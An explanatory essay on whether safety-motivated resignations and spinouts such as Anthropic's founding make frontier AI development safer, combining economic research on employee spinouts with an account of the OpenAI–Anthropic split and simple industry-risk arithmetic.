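# Do Departures and Spinouts over Safety Make the AI Industry Safer?

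## Spinouts, departures over safety, and what would count as a safer industry

A spinout is a firm founded by former employees of another firm in the same industry. Several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) are spinouts, and some of their founders had left an earlier employer because they thought it was careless about danger. The best-known case is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started it in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough.

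Five years later, people who knew the company well disagreed in public about whether it had made the world safer. In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended its record in a long post, which Constantin (2026) summarised in *I take responsibility*. The next month, in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) described leaving Anthropic partly because of a loss of confidence that the world was better off for its existence.

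Safety in this dispute means safety from catastrophe, such as an AI system helping a small group make a biological weapon or escaping human control. The dispute concerns frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. An employee who comes to think a frontier lab is careless can stay and argue, leave, or leave and start a competitor that tries to do better. A careful competitor may teach or shame the other labs into caution, but it also adds another company to a competition that rewards speed.

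### Spinouts and parent firms

Economists have studied spinouts for decades. *Employee spinouts along the value chain* (Adams, Bahoo-Torodi and colleagues, 2024) defines an "employee spinout" as any new, independent venture founded by former employees of established firms, and notes that other researchers often write "spinoff". In the business press, a spin-off is usually a division that a company sells or floats on the stock market. The paper's broad definition includes ventures founded by people who left a computer maker to design chips, and by an engineer who left a chip maker to build optical switches for telephone networks. In the narrower sense that matters for rivalry between AI labs, the founders stay in their industry, and their former employer is called the parent firm.

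Same-industry spinouts are far more common in some industries than in others. Adams and colleagues report that they made up 429 of the 936 start-ups that entered semiconductors between 1996 and 2007, or 45%. In AI, they made up 119 of 1,175 between 1980 and 2014, or 10%, though Adams and colleagues note that the industry was young and had few parent firms for founders to leave. The AI count ends before OpenAI existed and includes modest businesses, such as a maker of software for understanding legal language. It is therefore a poor guide to frontier labs, whose founders have usually worked at a rival.

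The definition of a spinout does not depend on the founders' motives. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports on a $5 billion start-up whose founders include former Google DeepMind researchers. They want to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human, using the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Their company is a spinout regardless of what they thought of DeepMind's caution.

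### When a departure is over safety

A safety-driven departure is a resignation in which the person gives concern about how their employer handles danger as a main reason for leaving, whatever they do next. Jacob Coxon's is a clear case. He quit Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there, and 100 million people saw his warnings on social media, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

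The definition relies on stated reasons because outsiders cannot observe motives, and people seldom have only one. Some of Nolan's sources said that personal conflict between Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also contributed to the 2021 split. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned early in 2026 with a letter about a world "in peril". Landymore, writing for the news site Futurism, found the letter painfully short of specifics. Sharma's resignation counts as safety-driven only if one reads the letter's hints of tension inside the company as a complaint about how Anthropic handled danger.

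Employers sometimes dispute an employee's reasons for leaving. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, writing as So8res, recalls a television interview in which Amodei insisted that Coxon's concerns were not primarily about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that interpretation almost immediately. When the two accounts differ, the departing employee's is the one to rely on.

### Where people go

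Leavers have five main destinations, and only one of them adds a competitor.

Some people who leave over safety start a rival lab, as Amodei and his colleagues did, and others join an existing one. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024, wrote that safety there had lost out to products, and joined Anthropic later that month. A move like his shifts skill from one lab to another without changing the number of labs.

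Others go to evaluators and nonprofits, which try to influence the labs from outside. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced a move to METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, and said one reason was the need to show that independent checks are possible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies.

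A few of those who leave go into government. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start a research nonprofit, and in 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He left to pursue his own research, not in protest, so his departure does not fit the definition above, but his career shows that the same person can go first to a nonprofit and then to government.

The rest leave the industry, at least for a time, and some campaign. Coxon spoke to demonstrators outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should be run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

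### A family tree of frontier labs

| Lab | Founded | Where founders had worked before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Google, and companies outside AI |
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI |
| xAI | 2023 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and others |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | OpenAI; one founder came from investing |

The founders of all four appealed to safety in some form. Altman, Elon Musk, the Google researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others started OpenAI as a nonprofit because they did not want any single company, especially Google, to control advanced AI. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he set up xAI and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He later argued that an AI built to seek the truth would be the safest kind. Musk had co-founded and funded OpenAI but was never its employee, so xAI counts as a spinout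 because of the engineers who founded it with him. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. A month later he and two partners announced Safe Superintelligence, which he said would do nothing else until it had built a safe superintelligence.

OpenAI is thus a parent firm, in whole or in part, of the three younger labs, and Sutskever appears in the tree twice.

### One firm's safety and the industry's

Industry-wide safety is the chance that no company in the industry causes a catastrophe, which is different from how careful any one company is. Anthropic's safety framework, the published policy that links dangerous capabilities in its models to the safeguards it promises, reflects this difference. Anthropic used to commit to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the steps the company expects to take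 regardless of anyone else from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic reasons that total risk depends on many developers. If a careful lab paused while others released models with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet.

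The argument has a sound premise, though it is convenient for a company that wants to keep going. The premise applies to founding a lab as much as to a pause.

A new lab can raise the industry's total risk even if it is safer than every existing lab. Suppose, for illustration, that two labs each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next ten years, and that accidents at different labs are independent. The chance that neither causes one is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the industry's risk is 19%. Now a group of worried employees starts a third lab with a risk of only 4%. The chance of no catastrophe falls to 0.81 × 0.96, or about 0.778, so the industry's risk rises to 22.2%, even though the average risk per firm has fallen from 10% to 8%.

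The new lab can repair this only by changing what the others do. To bring the total back to 19%, it would have to get each of the older labs from 10% down to about 8.1%. More generally, if *n* older labs each go from risk *p* to risk *q* when a lab with risk *e* enters, industry-wide safety improves only if

(1 − *q*)ⁿ × (1 − *e*) > (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With five older labs instead of two, each would need to fall only to about 9.3%. A good example therefore helps more when there are more labs, if all of them follow it.

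| Situation | Older labs' risks | New lab's risk | Industry's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new lab | 10%, 10% | – | 19.0% |
| Careful lab enters, the others carry on as before | 10%, 10% | 4% | 22.2% |
| Careful lab enters, its parent firm becomes less careful | 13%, 10% | 4% | 24.8% |
| Careful lab enters, both older labs hurry | 12%, 12% | 4% | 25.7% |
| Careful lab enters, both older labs copy its practices | 7%, 7% | 4% | 17.0% |
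| An ordinary lab enters instead | 10%, 10% | 10% | 27.1% |

Real accidents would not be independent. Labs that use similar methods may share blind spots, and if the new lab could fail only in circumstances where an older one fails anyway, it would add nothing to the 19%. Depending on the overlap, the new lab adds between zero and four points, and it cannot lower the total unless the other labs change their behavior. The calculation also leaves out timing. If a new lab makes dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, everyone has less time to work out safeguards, which would raise every lab's risk of an accident.

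### Four channels

A departure or a spinout can move these numbers in four ways.

Inheritance is the knowledge, routines and values that founders carry from the parent firm into a spinout. The research that Adams and colleagues survey covers technical knowledge, managerial skill, familiarity with customers and regulations, organisational procedures, and contacts. In the example, inheritance affects whether the new lab's risk is 4% or 10%. It also affects how soon the lab reaches the frontier, because founders who know how to test a large model may well know how to train one.

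Departures over safety can make the parent firm more or less safe. The people who argued for caution are gone, and their successors may care less. Benton describes safety researchers still at the labs who fear that less conscientious people will take their place if they stop. But a public resignation may also frighten managers into reform.

Anthropic's strategy relies on diffusion, the spread of a practice from the firm that began it to other firms. The company calls this a "race to the top", in which it competes at the frontier so that its safety practices put pressure on rivals to match them. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. This is stronger evidence from a critic than it would be from the company, though it is still a judgement rather than a measurement.

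Each new lab adds competitive pressure on the others, since all of them want the same customers, researchers and investors. Benton argues that this competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind is too damaging. Theorists study this trade-off with mathematical race models, in which firms competing to be first choose between speed and safety.

Diffusion and competition are hard to separate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Amodei's October post, in which he argues that the race to the top works far better when the company practising it is at the frontier. If he is right, a safety-minded lab gets most of its influence from the same position that makes its rivals hurry, and whether it makes the industry safer depends on which effect is larger.

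### Compared with what?

Whether a departure or a new firm raises or lowers risk depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. The careful lab in the example raised the industry's risk from 19% to 22.2% compared with a world of two labs. But if the same money and talent would otherwise have gone into a third lab no more careful than the first two, the risk would have been 27.1%, and the careful lab lowered it by almost five points.

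Anthropic can be judged against many possible baselines. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and either won or lost the arguments there, or they might have gone to universities or nonprofits while investors backed someone else. Anyone who calls the company good or bad for safety has chosen one of these baselines, often without saying so.

The history of AI labs cannot settle the choice by itself. Four labs are a small sample, and they are not independent cases because they share founders and a parent firm. The years after Anthropic's founding also brought ChatGPT and a surge of investment, and nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic. No lab has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale at issue, so observers cannot use catastrophes to tell careful labs from careless ones. They must rely on indirect evidence such as published policies, smaller incidents and release dates.

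The best-informed people also have a stake in the answer. Amodei runs a company valued at about a trillion dollars. Zarkesh argues that a lab that justifies its speed by saying its rivals can't be trusted gains a reason to keep thinking badly of them. People who have resigned have a reason to defend their decision.

Older industries have had many more spinouts than AI. The semiconductor industry alone produced hundreds, and researchers can compare their founders, their parent firms and how they fared. Such comparisons are useful for studying what spinouts inherit from their parent firms and what happens to those firms afterward. They are of little use for studying catastrophe, because a failed chip company mainly harms its investors and staff. Evidence on how an added competitor affects danger has to come from race models and from industries where accidents are frequent enough to count.

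## How disagreements lead employees to found rival firms

In 1906, the head of sales and the chief engineer of Olds Motor Works, an early leader of the American car industry, proposed a new four-cylinder car. The family that controlled the company withdrew its support at the last minute, and the two men left to build the car elsewhere. In 1981, a research manager at the laser maker Spectra-Physics saw more promise in a miniature laser than the company did and left to help found Uniphase, whose small lasers led to hand-held scanners.

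In *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, Klepper and Thompson (2009) collected stories of spinouts in the car, semiconductor and laser industries. They concluded that economists had overlooked a common cause of spinouts, in which senior people fail to persuade their colleagues about what the firm should do and leave to do it themselves. *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Klepper and Thompson, 2005), an earlier version of this work, reports that nine of the 13 spinouts that produced leading makes of American cars began with a disagreement. These stories concern successful firms and come partly from their founders, so they probably overstate how often the person who left was right.

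### A model of disagreement

Klepper and Thompson imagine a firm run by a team of managers. The best strategy is a number, θ, that nobody knows; it might stand for the ideal size of car. If the firm chooses strategy *x*, its value is

*v* = *A* − (*x* − θ)²,

where *A* is the most the firm could be worth. A small miss costs little and a large one costs a great deal.

All the managers start with the same best guess of θ, zero. In each period, every manager receives a private, imprecise signal about θ and honestly tells the others what he or she now believes. Everyone then updates by Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to more reliable evidence. The firm adopts an average of the managers' estimates, weighted by each manager's influence over decisions.

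In some firms one manager, the dissident, has better information than the rest. The variance of the dissident's signals is smaller by a fraction α. The dissident knows this, but the colleagues believe that everyone's signals are equally good. Klepper and Thompson base this assumption on their cases, in which key decision-makers often lacked the background to judge a new idea. The colleagues therefore average all the signals equally, while the dissident gives his or her own 1/(1 − α) times the weight of anyone else's, so they reach different estimates from the same signals.

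Let Δ be the gap between the dissident's estimate and the strategy the firm adopts. As the dissident sees it, the firm's expected value is *A*, minus a loss from the dissident's own remaining uncertainty about θ, minus Δ². The uncertainty would follow the dissident to a new firm, but the last loss would vanish. If starting a firm costs *k*, the dissident leaves as soon as

Δ² ≥ *k*.

Klepper and Thompson illustrate the model with five equally influential managers, a start-up cost of 1, α = 0.4, and variances of 100 for both the initial uncertainty and an ordinary signal. Suppose that after one period the four colleagues' signals average zero and the dissident's is 30. With these variances, each manager's estimate moves halfway from the initial guess of zero to his or her weighted average of the signals. The colleagues give each signal a weight of 20%, for an average of 6 and an estimate of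 3. The dissident gives his or her own signal a weight of 29.4%, for an average of 8.8 and an estimate of 4.4. The firm adopts the average of the five estimates, 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4.4, or about 3.3. The dissident leaves because the squared gap between his or her estimate and the firm's, 1.13² = 1.28, exceeds the start-up cost of 1.

| Dissident's signal | Dissident's influence | Dissident's estimate | Firm's strategy | Δ² | Result |
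|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 2.94 | 2.19 | 0.57 | Stays |
| 30 | 20% | 4.41 | 3.28 | 1.28 | Leaves |
| 30 | 50% | 4.41 | 3.71 | 0.50 | Stays |
| 30, and colleagues know how reliable it is | 20% | 4.41 | 4.41 | 0 | Stays |

In this model, a dissident's decision to leave depends as much on influence as on evidence. A dissident with half the say stays, but the same person with the same evidence leaves if a new owner cuts that share to a fifth. α matters even more. The chance that the firm ever produces a spinout is about 3% with these values, but about 95% if α is 0.8.

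The disagreement disappears in the last row of the table, as a well-known result in economic theory implies. Robert Aumann argued in 1976 that rational people who start with the same assumptions and know each other's opinions cannot go on disagreeing. A colleague's opinion is evidence. If she still disagrees after hearing mine, she has probably seen something I haven't, so I should move towards her view. She should reason the same way about me, and the exchange continues until we agree.

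A theory of disagreement therefore has to assume that someone is not fully informed or not fully rational. In 2005 Klepper and Thompson assumed a mild form of irrationality based on solipsism, the doctrine that only one's own mind is certain to exist. In other early work they assumed that everyone is overconfident and gives too much weight to their own signals. The 2009 version assumes instead that the dissident knows better.

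### What the theory explains

The model is meant to account for five patterns that researchers had found in studies of many industries.

| Pattern | Where researchers found it | Explanation in the model |
|---|---|---|
| The rate of spinouts rises until the parent is about 14 years old, then falls | Cars, lasers, semiconductors and law firms, but not disk drives or tyres | A gap takes time to open, and later everyone has nearly learned the best strategy |
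| Spinouts are more common around a takeover by a firm from another industry | Cars, biotechnology, lasers and semiconductors | New owners reduce the dissident's influence |
| Better firms produce more spinouts | Cars, tyres, semiconductors, disk drives and lasers | The dissident's information also helps the parent |
| Better parents have better spinouts | Cars, tyres, semiconductors, disk drives and law firms, but not lasers | The same person improves both |
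| Spinouts do better than other new firms | Cars, disk drives, lasers, medical devices, tyres and wine | Founders have already learned a good deal about the best strategy |

The theory fits all five patterns, but some of the fit comes from its assumptions. Klepper and Thompson concede that the success of spinouts is "virtually built into the model" once the dissidents have superior ideas, and that the late fall in the spinout rate depends on a fixed strategic target, which is an odd assumption for a young industry. The model is more convincing on a fact they did not build into it. Good firms such as Olds and the chip maker Fairchild produced most of their spinouts when they were already in decline. In the model, a serious disagreement usually means that some managers have received misleading signals, so the firm is doing badly when the dissident leaves.

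### Stolen ideas, pay and ability

Klepper and Thompson's 2005 paper shows that employers of the founders of leading spinouts often knew exactly what the idea was and did not want it. This is evidence against one group of alternative theories in economics, in which employees hide valuable discoveries and start their own firms because their employers cannot credibly promise a fair reward. Employers tend to see such spinouts as theft. These theories also don't explain why people leave after takeovers.

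Other economists think the firm understands the idea but rejects it, either because it would take sales from existing products or because it lies outside the firm's expertise. In cars and lasers, however, parent firms had often begun the work themselves. Klepper and Thompson add that employees would hardly have been so frustrated by a refusal if they could see a sound commercial reason for it. Still others think employees learn how to compete and then use that knowledge in their own firms. This explains why spinouts from strong parents have done well, but not why so many founders pursued ideas their parent had turned down.

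Pay matters in some cases. Charles Sporck, Fairchild's head of production, left for National Semiconductor partly because his stock options were small, and the American president of the laser maker Lambda-Physik founded a competitor after a dispute over compensation. Klepper and Thompson judge that most founders mainly wanted to pursue ideas they believed in. That judgment calls for some caution, because founders would rather be remembered for their ideas than for their grievances about pay.

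*Spin-offs* (Cabral and Wang, 2010) explains spinouts without relying on disagreement. In its model, employees leave when they learn either that they would make good entrepreneurs or that their employer is doomed and they have little to lose. Frederick Chandler, the top designer at the Lozier car company, is an example of the first case. He left with several executives in 1913 and built a successful firm. The Campbell brothers are an example of the second. They left Emerson Motor Company in 1917, when it was facing fraud proceedings, and went on making the same car, but their new company was in receivership by May 1919. The model predicts that spinouts from parents that survive will last longer than spinouts from parents that fail, and Cabral and Wang found this pattern among American car makers.

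These theories can all be true of the same person. Someone who has just led a successful project has learned something about their ability, and is also likely to be more confident in an argument about strategy.

### OpenAI, 2017 to 2020

Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people, wrote the fullest account of the split that produced Anthropic, published in *The Atlantic* on September 29, 2026. Two Chinese articles summarise his findings, 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* and 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026). Keach Hagey and Berber Jin had reported much of the same story for *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2026, in an article that To Vima republished.

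The disagreement began in 2017, when Elon Musk was withdrawing from OpenAI and the organisation needed money. According to Hagey and Jin, a policy adviser Dario Amodei had hired gave a talk on how OpenAI might coordinate AI companies and eventually governments. The talk gave Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, the idea of raising money by selling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought that selling AGI to Russia and China was close to treason, and considered quitting.

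Roose's sources called this the "Countries Plan". According to 量子位, it started as an international consortium to share the benefits and manage the risks, and became a contest in which governments would pay for priority access. 龙 describes an auction devised by Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who reasoned that governments would eventually seize AGI from private companies, so OpenAI might as well sell it and use the money. In December 2017 Amodei wrote to them that the plan would intensify an arms race and undermine OpenAI's moral legitimacy, and might lead to human rights atrocities.

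An OpenAI spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that the company had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Hagey and Jin's sources also describe a proposed sale, so the denial is hard to accept in full. All the accounts agree, however, that OpenAI dropped the idea.

Two years later Amodei fought over a promise in OpenAI's charter known as the merge-and-assist clause. Tech Brew explains that the clause would oblige OpenAI to stop competing with another company that came closer to building AGI safely, and to give that company its resources. When Microsoft was negotiating a $1 billion investment in 2019, Amodei gave Sam Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this clause at the top. *The New Yorker*, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, reports that Altman agreed, and that Amodei then found a provision in the deal that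 let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. In Roose's version, summarised by 龙, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had refused the term, and Amodei suspected that Altman had never pressed for it. The accounts differ on what Altman promised, but in both Amodei concluded that Altman had deceived him.

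Other incidents deepened the mistrust. In 2018 Altman assured Amodei that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Amodei later learned that Altman had told those two they could fire him. During the private test of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, Amodei asked for the list of approved customers and came to believe that Altman had given him a shortened one. Altman also accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, another senior employee, of plotting against him, and said that a colleague had told him so, which the colleague denied. Altman has since said that he accused the pair only of "political behavior".

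In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book on OpenAI, Karen Hao (2025) explains why such quarrels seemed so grave to Amodei. He took the possibility that AI might devastate civilisation very seriously, so he saw habits that might seem ordinary in a Silicon Valley executive as immoral and a risk to humanity.

Some motives were less lofty. Hagey and Jin report disputes over credit, promotion and who could work on the language models. Amodei was angry to be left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. According to 龙, OpenAI employees privately describe the Amodeis as hungry for power and eager to display their virtue.

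Klepper and Thompson's model fits Amodei's departure well. Before he left, he asked for much more influence. He wanted to report directly to the board and the safety team to have a veto over new products. In the model, a dissident who makes every decision never leaves, and a veto would have given Amodei's side complete control over one kind of decision. Altman refused. Amodei's group had meanwhile been discussing money and computing hardware in a private chat channel. In negotiations they called "the Divorce", they won the right to recruit OpenAI staff for several weeks and to take some research documents. These terms lowered *k*, the cost of starting a firm. In December 2020, Amodei and six colleagues announced their departure at a staff meeting.

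The split is hard to explain as the result of a discovery hidden from OpenAI. Amodei had argued in a 26-page internal paper in 2017 that AI models become more intelligent as they grow larger, and OpenAI adopted the idea enthusiastically. Cabral and Wang's theory fits better, because by 2020 Amodei had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which gave him good reason to think he could run a laboratory. The evidence does not show whether he would have left without that success.

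The model also leaves out much of what the two sides fought about. Its managers share a goal and differ only about how to reach it. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. The dispute was thus partly about aims, and people with different aims can share all their information and still part ways. The model also assumes that managers report their beliefs honestly. Amodei had stopped believing what Altman told him, and without that trust, further discussion does little to bring people's views closer.

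### Leaving to keep the old approach

Amodei's main complaints were about what OpenAI was giving up. Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, point out that many founders have wanted to continue something old. In their model, a firm uses technology *x* and its managers are considering a switch to *y*, whose value nobody knows. Some managers leave because they believe in *y* and the firm will not adopt it, while others leave because the firm does adopt it and they would rather pay for a new company than abandon *x*.

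If *x* is a way of running an AI laboratory, Amodei fits the second description. He objected to commercialisation because OpenAI's founders had promised to work without needing financial returns, and his chief demand in 2019 was to keep a clause already in the charter. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, which has no other products to sell, looks like a purer attempt to preserve a research laboratory. If *x* is a technology, the model does not fit Amodei, because OpenAI was not abandoning large language models and he had done as much as anyone to persuade it to build them.

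A new company can also preserve a product more easily than a safety commitment. An engineer who prefers the old car can keep building it whatever the former employer does. The merge-and-assist clause, however, was a promise to stop competing with a safer project, meant to avoid a race in the last stages before AGI. A founder can write the same promise into a new company's charter, but the new company adds another competitor and doesn't strengthen the old company's promise.

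Klepper and Thompson leave out a spinout's effects on competition to keep their model simple. Their dissident compares the value of two firms and ignores how the departure affects everyone else. This omission is fairly harmless for a car maker, but for a frontier lab it excludes the question of industry-wide safety.

### How much a founder's confidence is worth

People who leave a lab over safety and found their own generally believe the new lab will be safer. Their belief is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because it also led them to leave.

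Suppose ten senior employees each consider starting a lab. Each new lab would be as dangerous as their employer, with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but none of them knows this. Each makes an honest estimate of the new lab's risk, with a typical error of four percentage points in either direction. The most optimistic of the ten will on average put the risk at about 4%. If that person leaves and the nine less hopeful employees stay, the public hears from a sincere and well-informed founder who expects the new lab to be less than half as dangerous as the old one.

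The two versions of Klepper and Thompson's theory show why outsiders find it hard to tell whether a departing founder is better informed or overconfident. In the 2009 version, the dissident has better information than their colleagues, while in the earlier one, everyone overrates their own information. In both, the person who leaves trusts their own judgement more than their colleagues do. Giving up a good job and taking on the cost of a new firm shows that the founder is sincere, but an overconfident founder would do the same.

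In most industries, the market eventually shows which dissenting founders were right. Customers bought Chandler's cars, while the Campbells' company failed within two years. Spinouts do well on average partly because many founders knew something their employers had missed, and this is the best argument for taking dissidents seriously. But sales show whether a founder was right about products, and an AI lab can sell a great deal while being wrong about the risk of a catastrophe.

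Seven people left OpenAI together, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they were right than seven independent judgements would be, because they had worked closely together and shared private channels. Former colleagues also told Roose that Amodei would often settle an argument by declaring a course of action morally right. Hao observes that OpenAI's safety camp and its opponents both claimed a moral authority to keep control of AI development. Daniela Amodei was less certain when she spoke to Roose years later, and wondered whether Anthropic might accidentally make things worse.

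Dario Amodei's 2017 paper was right about scale, which is a good reason to listen to his forecasts of AI's capabilities. It is much weaker evidence of whether a company under his control would resist the commercial pressures he believed had corrupted OpenAI.

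## What founders take with them

Founders who leave over a disagreement take more with them than the idea they argued for, and may copy much of how the parent firm works without thinking about it. For a lab founded over safety, it matters whether its founders carry caution out of the parent firm as readily as the ability to build powerful models. The most detailed measurements of what spinouts inherit from their parent firms come from makers of computer disk drives.

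### Two kinds of know-how

*Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004) studied the disk-drive industry from 1977 to 1997. Of the 153 firms that entered in those years, 40 were spinouts. Their founders had all been senior employees of the parent firm, and nearly three-quarters had worked in research or production.

The researchers scored each firm from 0 to 1 on two kinds of know-how. For the technical score, they took each diameter of drive the firm made, compared the data its best drive stored per square inch with that of the best drive on the market, and averaged the results. The pioneering score was the share of new, smaller diameters that the firm had sold within a year of their introduction. A firm that had seen three new diameters arrive and had sold two of them in that time scored 0.67.

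A firm strong in either kind of know-how was more likely to produce spinouts, but the two effects did not add together. For a firm with average technology, the estimates imply that a perfect record of pioneering raised the yearly chance of a spinout more than sixfold. For a firm with the best technology, the same record cut the chance by about a fifth. These figures are rough because they are based on only 40 spinouts. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to frustration, since engineers whose inventions never reach the market have both a grievance and an opportunity. The founders of Conner Peripherals, for example, came from two companies that had developed a 3.5-inch drive and decided not to sell it.

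Spinouts resembled their parents. Those whose parents were at the technical frontier scored about 0.08 higher over their whole lives than those whose parents were halfway there, a modest difference. At founding, 36 of the 40 spinouts scored at least as high as their parents. That comparison somewhat favors the spinouts, because a new firm with one modern drive has no older models to lower its average.

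Spinouts from pioneering firms were also more likely than other firms to be pioneers. *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility* (Franco and Filson, 2000) used the same industry data and found that five of the 15 spinouts from pioneering parents were pioneers (33%), compared with 12 of the other 177 firms (6.8%). Agarwal and colleagues present the 6.8% as the rate for spinouts whose parents were not pioneers, but the comparison group includes every other firm in the industry, most of which were not spinouts. The gap therefore combines the effect of being a spinout with the effect of having a pioneering parent.

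The table compares three types of entrant with start-ups that had no connection to the industry.

| Type of entrant | Technical score | Pioneering score | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinout | 0.14 higher | 0.17 higher | Better |
| Venture backed by a disk-drive firm | 0.13 higher | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Established firm from another industry | 0.13 lower | 0.11 lower | No clear difference |

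The survival result already accounts for differences in know-how. Being a spinout helped a firm survive almost as much as moving from the bottom to the top of the technical scale, so founders must have brought something useful that neither know-how score measured.

### Paying to learn

Franco and Filson asked why firms would hire people who might leave with their secrets. In their model, a researcher who works for a more advanced firm learns its know-how with probability λ and can then use it to start a company. Let *V* be the value of a person's future career, which depends on what he or she knows, and let β be the weight people give to the next period. If the researcher could earn *W* outside the industry, the firm needs to pay only

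*w* = *W* − βλ(*V* of the firm's know-how − *V* of the researcher's own).

If the firm's know-how would add $1 million to the researcher's future, the chance of learning it is 20%, and the discount factor β is 0.9, the researcher will accept $180,000 less in pay. Employees pay for what they take through lower wages, so Franco and Filson conclude that the market needs no help from government. Society would even gain if every employee were certain to learn their employer's know-how.

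This model, like Klepper and Thompson's, leaves out the risk of catastrophe to outsiders. Changing a researcher's salary would not compensate those outsiders for that risk.

Franco and Filson tested the model's predictions about spinouts and survival, but not the one about pay. In several versions of their analysis, spinouts of technically strong parents tended to die sooner, contrary to the model's prediction, even though a spinout's own technical skill helped it survive. They attribute this to the difficulty of copying dense storage, which required slow, expensive development. Usually only large firms managed it, and small firms that tried mostly failed.

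Agarwal and colleagues, who include Franco, later concluded that a parent's capabilities improve a spinout's chances. But their survival test measures the spinout's know-how, not the parent's. Both papers conclude that skill helps a firm that acquires it, but they differ on whether having a skilled parent is enough.

A frontier lab depends on the kind of skill that founders of disk-drive companies found hard to take with them. People who know how to train a large model can do little with that knowledge until someone pays for the computers. A famous former employer helps founders raise that money, since investors who cannot judge a new technology often judge the founders by where they have worked.

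### Customers, regulators and working examples

In *Spawned with a silver spoon?*, Chatterji (2009) used financial and patent data to study medical device start-ups. Spinouts did better than other new firms, but technology taken from the parent was not the main reason. According to a summary from the journal's publisher, *Superior entrepreneurial performance is not driven by technical knowledge* (2009), the founders gained most from understanding the market and the rules. They could spot products that customers would accept and get those products through regulation efficiently.

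The value of this knowledge probably varies by industry, since medical devices need official approval and disk drives do not. Chatterji's result may still explain part of the survival advantage in disk drives that technical scores did not account for. It also suggests that AI founders may take more than algorithms with them. The future founders of Anthropic would have learned a good deal from OpenAI's private test of GPT-3 about who wanted such a model and how to control access to it.

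Some knowledge belongs to a working organisation and is hard for anyone to carry away. *Death Hurts, But It Isn't Fatal* (Hoetker and Agarwal, 2007) examined 5,179 disk-drive patents from 57 firms, 40 of which left the industry during the study, and counted how often other companies' patents cited each one. Until the 40 firms left, their patents were cited about as often as those of the firms that stayed. Afterwards, citations to an average patent from the departed firms fell by about 9% a year compared with what it would otherwise have received.

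The patents were still public, and the inventors were free to work elsewhere. Hoetker and Agarwal argue that competitors had lost a working example. While a firm is active, others can watch which inventions it develops, which it drops and how it gets past obstacles. Competitors might also have cited a defunct firm less because it could no longer sue them, or because its failure made its technology look worthless. But the drop in citations was larger for older firms, for patents that built on a firm's own earlier work and for inventions by large teams, as one would expect if the missing knowledge lay in the firm's routines. Each additional inventor raised citations by 3.4% while the firm was active and lowered them by 1.6% after it closed.

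Founders who leave as a group have an advantage over one person leaving alone, because they take some of their shared routines with them. But even a whole team has to work under new managers and incentives. The finding also lends modest support to Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier. If a lab closed on principle, its published safety policies would remain, but other labs could no longer watch people apply them. But a 9% fall in patent citations is a small effect, and patent citations are a distant proxy for the spread of caution.

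### Whether values pass on

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that the circumstances of an organisation's founding shape its structure and culture long afterwards, which researchers call imprinting. If he was right, the habits founders bring with them matter more than the small number of founders suggests.

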